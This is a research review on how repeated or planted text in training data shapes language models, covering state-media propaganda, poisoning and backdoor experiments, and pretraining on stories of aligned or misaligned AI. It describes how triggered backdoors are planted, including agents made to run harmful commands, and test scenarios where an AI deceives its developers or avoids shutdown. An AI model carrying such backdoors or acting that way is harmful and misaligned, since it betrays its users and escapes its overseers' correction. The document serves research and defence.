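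This experiment is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model. The additional training used only one kind of document, whereas 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated text. The scripted news also came at the end of pretraining, when text has more influence, as Waight and colleagues point out. They also updated only a small set of added weights, at a constant learning rate, unlike most commercial pretraining.

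The experiment also does not measure the effect of duplication. The researchers removed duplicates from both sets of news before training and did not compare many copies of a few scripts with single copies of many different scripts. The results could come from the content of the scripts, their consistent wording or the near-copies that remained.

### Answers in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned political attitudes from Chinese state media, they should express them more strongly in Chinese. For study 4, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

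In a larger test with a language model as the judge, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. Several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese. Study 5 found the same pattern with questions from real users, including 822 prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

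These comparisons show that the language of a question matters, but not why. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about their own country without any instruction from the state. Companies may also do more to train their models to give balanced answers in English. Censorship is another possible cause, since a model trained on text with little criticism of the government could give favourable answers even if nobody had repeated an official article. Waight and colleagues treat censorship as part of state media control, but the distinction between censorship and copying matters to developers because removing copies would not restore the missing criticism.

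### The comparison of 37 countries

Study 6 extended the test to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in each country's national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

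For countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. For those with the most press freedom, answers in the national language differed little or were slightly less favourable. The pattern appeared only in questions about the country itself, not in questions about China or the United States. It remained when the researchers compared the answers with Spanish ones instead of English ones. The four models tested are now outdated, but Good Authority reports the same pattern in a test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries.

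Countries with little press freedom differ from other countries in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text available in their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control explains the results together better than any alternative. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weakest at the step that matters most for duplication, because nobody has trained two models from scratch that differ only in whether their training data included the scripted articles and their copies.

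The studies have drawn little published criticism. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* (2026), objects that the same criteria would apply to patriotic stories in American textbooks and newspapers, and argues that the main difference is that the researchers live in the United States. This does not contradict the findings. Waight and colleagues also say that any institution large enough to fill the web with consistent text could have a similar influence, and they found signs of this in models' answers about national vaccination schedules. But the objection is a reminder that English is not a neutral standard for judging answers in other languages.

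### State media in other languages

Counting pages by website gives a very different estimate from matching their text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* collected 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb2, using the web addresses of known outlets to identify them. Its definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the researchers also recorded the outlets whose content a government controlled. The last column below is the product of the other two.

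| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues matched. The two studies used different corpora and different sets of state media, so the figures are not directly comparable. But counting pages by web address misses copies of official articles on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of their matches. The influence of state media in the other languages could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

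In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The sharp change after 2024 came mostly from independent outlets blocking web crawlers. The 2025 classification also counts the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled, which earlier versions did not. Under the 2022 classification, the controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

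The 118 million articles include copies from different snapshots, and removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million. The researchers kept the duplicates because training a model on FineWeb would include them too.

### Search results and the Pravda network

State media can also affect a chatbot's answers without being in its training data. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's prompt. According to a memo by the Washington think tank FDD (2026), chatbots often direct users to state media because it is free to read, while many leading Western news sites charge for access.

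*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested this route using territorial disputes. When the researchers put articles from one country's state media in a model's prompt, the model's answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreign readers had the strongest effect. The model's weights stayed the same, so the result is not evidence of what a model learns from such articles in training, or how many copies that would take.

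The same distinction matters for the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. If a chatbot with web search links to one of these sites, the link shows that its search tool found the page, not that the model trained on it. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims without a link may still have found the claim through search or learned it from another website.

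To test whether a model learned such claims in training, researchers would have to turn off web search and use claims that appeared almost nowhere outside the network's pages. They would also need to compare the model with a similar one trained before the claims were published, or without those pages. If the training corpus is open, they could check directly which of the pages it contains.

Counting the sites in such a network would not reveal how many copies of an article a model trains on, because deduplication may keep only one copy in each language. If the developer deduplicates each crawl separately, one copy per language may remain from each crawl.

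In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) quotes an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, who says that foreign propaganda outlets often have "the primary purpose of infecting the AI models". Waight and her co-authors write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try in future. A government can also influence a model without intending to, and a deliberate attempt can fail if developers remove the pages from the training data.

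Some developers try to remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers in Latvia blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of those documents. Filtering by topic can catch propaganda that has spread to ordinary websites, which a list of blocked addresses misses, but it also deletes accurate or critical writing on the same subjects.

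## How much repetition it takes to fix a behaviour

A corpus can repeat a way of responding without repeating any text. A thousand web pages might each answer a different question in the same mocking tone. A search for shared passages would find nothing, but a model could still learn the tone. The important questions are how many documents must show the pattern for a model to learn it, and whether that number has to grow with the corpus.

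### 250 planted documents

The largest experiment on this question comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they worry about it because anyone can publish text that a crawler may collect.

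As is usual, the larger models trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of the largest model's training data.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

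Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text a model generated. An increase of 50 already means noticeably damaged text, and 250 documents produced an increase of over 200 by the end of training.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switched from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The result also held for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these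 results implies that the larger dataset needs only about a sixth more planted examples, but they caution that other formulas could fit almost as well.

The number of examples needed depends on how the model is trained. Reducing GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number required for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Why dilution seemed to have no effect

In the Hubble experiments, a model memorized a text less well when the corpus grew but the number of copies of that text stayed the same. Souly and colleagues found almost no such dilution. One possible reason is that they trained larger models on their larger corpora. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could have offset the dilution.

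Larger models do seem to need fewer examples, but the researchers also tested corpus size separately, by training the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. On the half-size corpus, 100 documents were too few. If the number needed grew in proportion to the corpus, the double-size corpus, which is four times as large, would have required more than 400, but 250 were enough. So model size cannot be the whole explanation.

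However, the experiment could easily have missed a weaker form of dilution. The researchers tried nothing between 100 and 250, so the results would have looked the same if the number needed had risen from 110 to 240. The Hubble results are also compatible with weak dilution. With 256 copies, close to the 250 that Souly and colleagues tried, Hubble's membership tests identified the planted texts almost perfectly even in the larger corpus. The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

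Another possible explanation is that models forget a triggered behaviour slowly, so the total number of examples matters more than their spacing. Souly and colleagues found some support for this when they stopped training Pythia on planted examples and the language switch became less reliable only gradually. They also introduced the examples about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and near the end. With the same learning rate, Pythia needed about the same number each time, so the ordinary text it had already seen did not make the behaviour harder to learn.

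The model could be forgetting slowly because the trigger is rare. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so little of it trains the model to continue the trigger differently. A passage from a novel, by contrast, consists of common words, and the rest of the corpus constantly adjusts what the model predicts after them. This explanation is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to compare rare and common triggers while changing only the amount of other text.

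*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports that harmless language-switching triggers still worked after training on trillions of tokens. This shows that a triggered behaviour can persist even when its examples are a tiny fraction of the training data, but not how the number of examples needed changes with the size of the corpus.

### When other examples strengthen a behaviour

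In some cases, adding ordinary examples makes a planted behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. Earlier work had shown that such lists can pass on a trait when both models start from the same weights, but this copy never answered in German.

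Researchers combined the 5,000 planted lists with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, so the planted lists made up less than 5% of the data. The model newly trained on this mix responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 planted lists alone had no effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists help the model work out what the German goes with. In the planted data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model can attribute the trait to the task. Ordinary lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that a student learns is:

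L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here *nₚ* is the number of planted examples and *n_c* the number of ordinary ones. *q* runs from 0 for unrelated ordinary examples to 1 for examples of the same task. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 planted lists alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists for the same task raises it to 0.76. More ordinary lists can hardly help, because the term *c*/*nₚ* keeps *L* below 0.77, a limit that only more planted examples can raise.

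The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Even with 100,000 ordinary lists, the model needed about 500 planted ones to learn the behaviour. When the researchers replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared.

The effect also occurred without a teacher model. After training on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name, a model rarely adopted a nineteenth-century persona. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use, it adopted one in 71.9% of its replies to Michael. But they tested only fine-tuning. In pretraining, most of the other text has nothing to do with the planted examples, so it would probably strengthen the effect much less.

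### Where more planted text is needed

A small number of documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but not to teach it a harder behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether planted text could make a model that operates a computer carry out a harmful command. With 2,500 planted documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, their largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of test prompts. With about 500,000 documents, it did so on 20%. The complexity of the behaviour may explain only part of the difference from Souly and colleagues' results, because they ran their main tests straight after pretraining, while Hu, Hu and colleagues ran theirs after several further stages of training.

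Planted text may also have to compete with what other documents say. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with planted text that favoured one of two named entities. In the smallest model, the preference for the favoured entity rose by 3.0 percentage points when the planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, by 9.5 at 0.01%, and by 18.6 at 0.1%. The effect grew gradually, with no sharp threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. A larger share of the same corpus also means more documents, so these results cannot show whether the share or the number matters.

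Later training can undo much of what planted text teaches. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their altered Pythia model on German questions answered in English, and the language switch almost disappeared. In the experiment with competing entities, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after training to follow instructions, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models retained the planted behaviour better. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters and the largest in the other experiment had 1.3 billion, so neither result reliably predicts how commercial models behave.

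These experiments all measured a specific response, whereas general damage to a model seems to depend on the share of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the share of corrupted tokens.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

The web contains much writing about AI, including fiction about machines that deceive people and research on how real systems might do so. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. This behaviour is a general tendency with no trigger, and the study used far more text to teach it than the backdoor experiments did.

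The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question had a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the AI's developers or avoiding shutdown. For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 stories, articles and papers in which an AI in a similar situation behaved well, and about as many in which it behaved badly. They held back the remaining questions to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents did not cover.

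They then compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were each trained on ordinary web text plus one set of the new documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

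| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which was just as clear on the held-back questions, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular scenarios. Documents about badly behaved AI had little effect, but on the first set of questions, the model trained on ordinary text already scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

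The researchers then gave all four models the same assistant training, using about 2 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect outlasted this training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

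The experiment shows that timing matters, though it was not designed to find the smallest amount of text that works. Adding 500 million tokens of documents about aligned AI in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading 5.5 billion tokens over the whole run. After training as an assistant, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the late documents and 13.2% with the documents spread throughout. Text near the end of training also had a strong effect in the Hubble experiments and in the fine-tuning on 6,400 scripted news articles.

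These results come from one training run per condition and from multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model would do in a long task. The later training also left out reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily and which could weaken the effect further.

### Familiar answers to altered questions

Some repeated patterns are accidental. Famous quotations and puzzles appear on many web pages, nearly always with the same ending, and a model can give that ending even when the question has changed.

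*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this, the "memo trap", which was a winning entry in a contest. One item asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The model has to choose between "heavy" and the familiar "fonder". On 936 such items, larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

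As an invented example, suppose that without the instruction a model gives "fonder" a probability of 0.9 and "heavy" a probability of 0.0001. The odds are 9,000 to 1, so the instruction has to change them by a factor of more than 9,000 to make "heavy" the more likely word. For a larger model that has memorized the saying more strongly, the odds in this example might be 100,000 to 1. But a larger model may also give more weight to instructions, and its answer depends on which effect is stronger.

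This may be why the trend sometimes reverses. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in the largest ones. Including one worked example in the prompt removed the steady decline on all eleven.

Similar failures persisted in much more capable models. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a set of Chinese problems with small changes to their conditions. The text part has 158 questions, according to *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025). Leading models' performance fell by more than half after the changes, and neither extra instructions nor examples fixed this.

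Models that process images have the same weakness. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added details to familiar pictures, such as a fourth stripe on an Adidas-like logo. When asked to count these details, models were correct only 17% of the time on average. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so familiar surroundings caused part of the problem. Accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, but fell when the reasoning got longer still.

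In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 30 riddles, changing a few words in each so that the trick was no longer needed. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. A model that still says the horse is called Friday is explaining a contradiction that the change removed.

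The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers gave some of the same riddles to each of 100 adults.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and answered 91% of all the riddles correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

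### Whether repetition is to blame

Researchers usually attribute these failures to how often the original appeared in the model's training data. The altered question could also be hard, or the riddle format could lead a model to answer as if there were a trick, even if that riddle was not in its training data.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested the first alternative with trivially easy versions of famous puzzles. Every model did better when the same easy problem appeared in a different setting. The models could therefore solve many of these problems, but the familiar wording interfered.

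Fascendini and colleagues provide evidence on the second. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the form of a riddle were the only cause, how well a model recalls a particular riddle should not predict these results. But recall is only a rough measure of the number of copies, because models memorize some texts more easily than others.

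None of these studies of altered puzzles, quotations and pictures counted how often the originals occurred in a model's training data. Most of the models' developers have not published that data, so outsiders could not have counted. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) counted word sequences in the Pile and found that Pythia-12B completed frequent ones more easily, but it did not test altered versions of them. It also found that "c)" occurs about twice as often as "d)", so frequency could affect which option a model picks on a multiple-choice test.

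Hubble provides the best evidence that repetition can cause this kind of failure. Inserting a WinoGrande question into the training data a randomly chosen number of times made the models worse at the reworded version, which has a different answer. The experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters and questions that few people would recognize. A similar experiment with invented riddles could show how many copies it takes before a model gives the original answer to a changed question.
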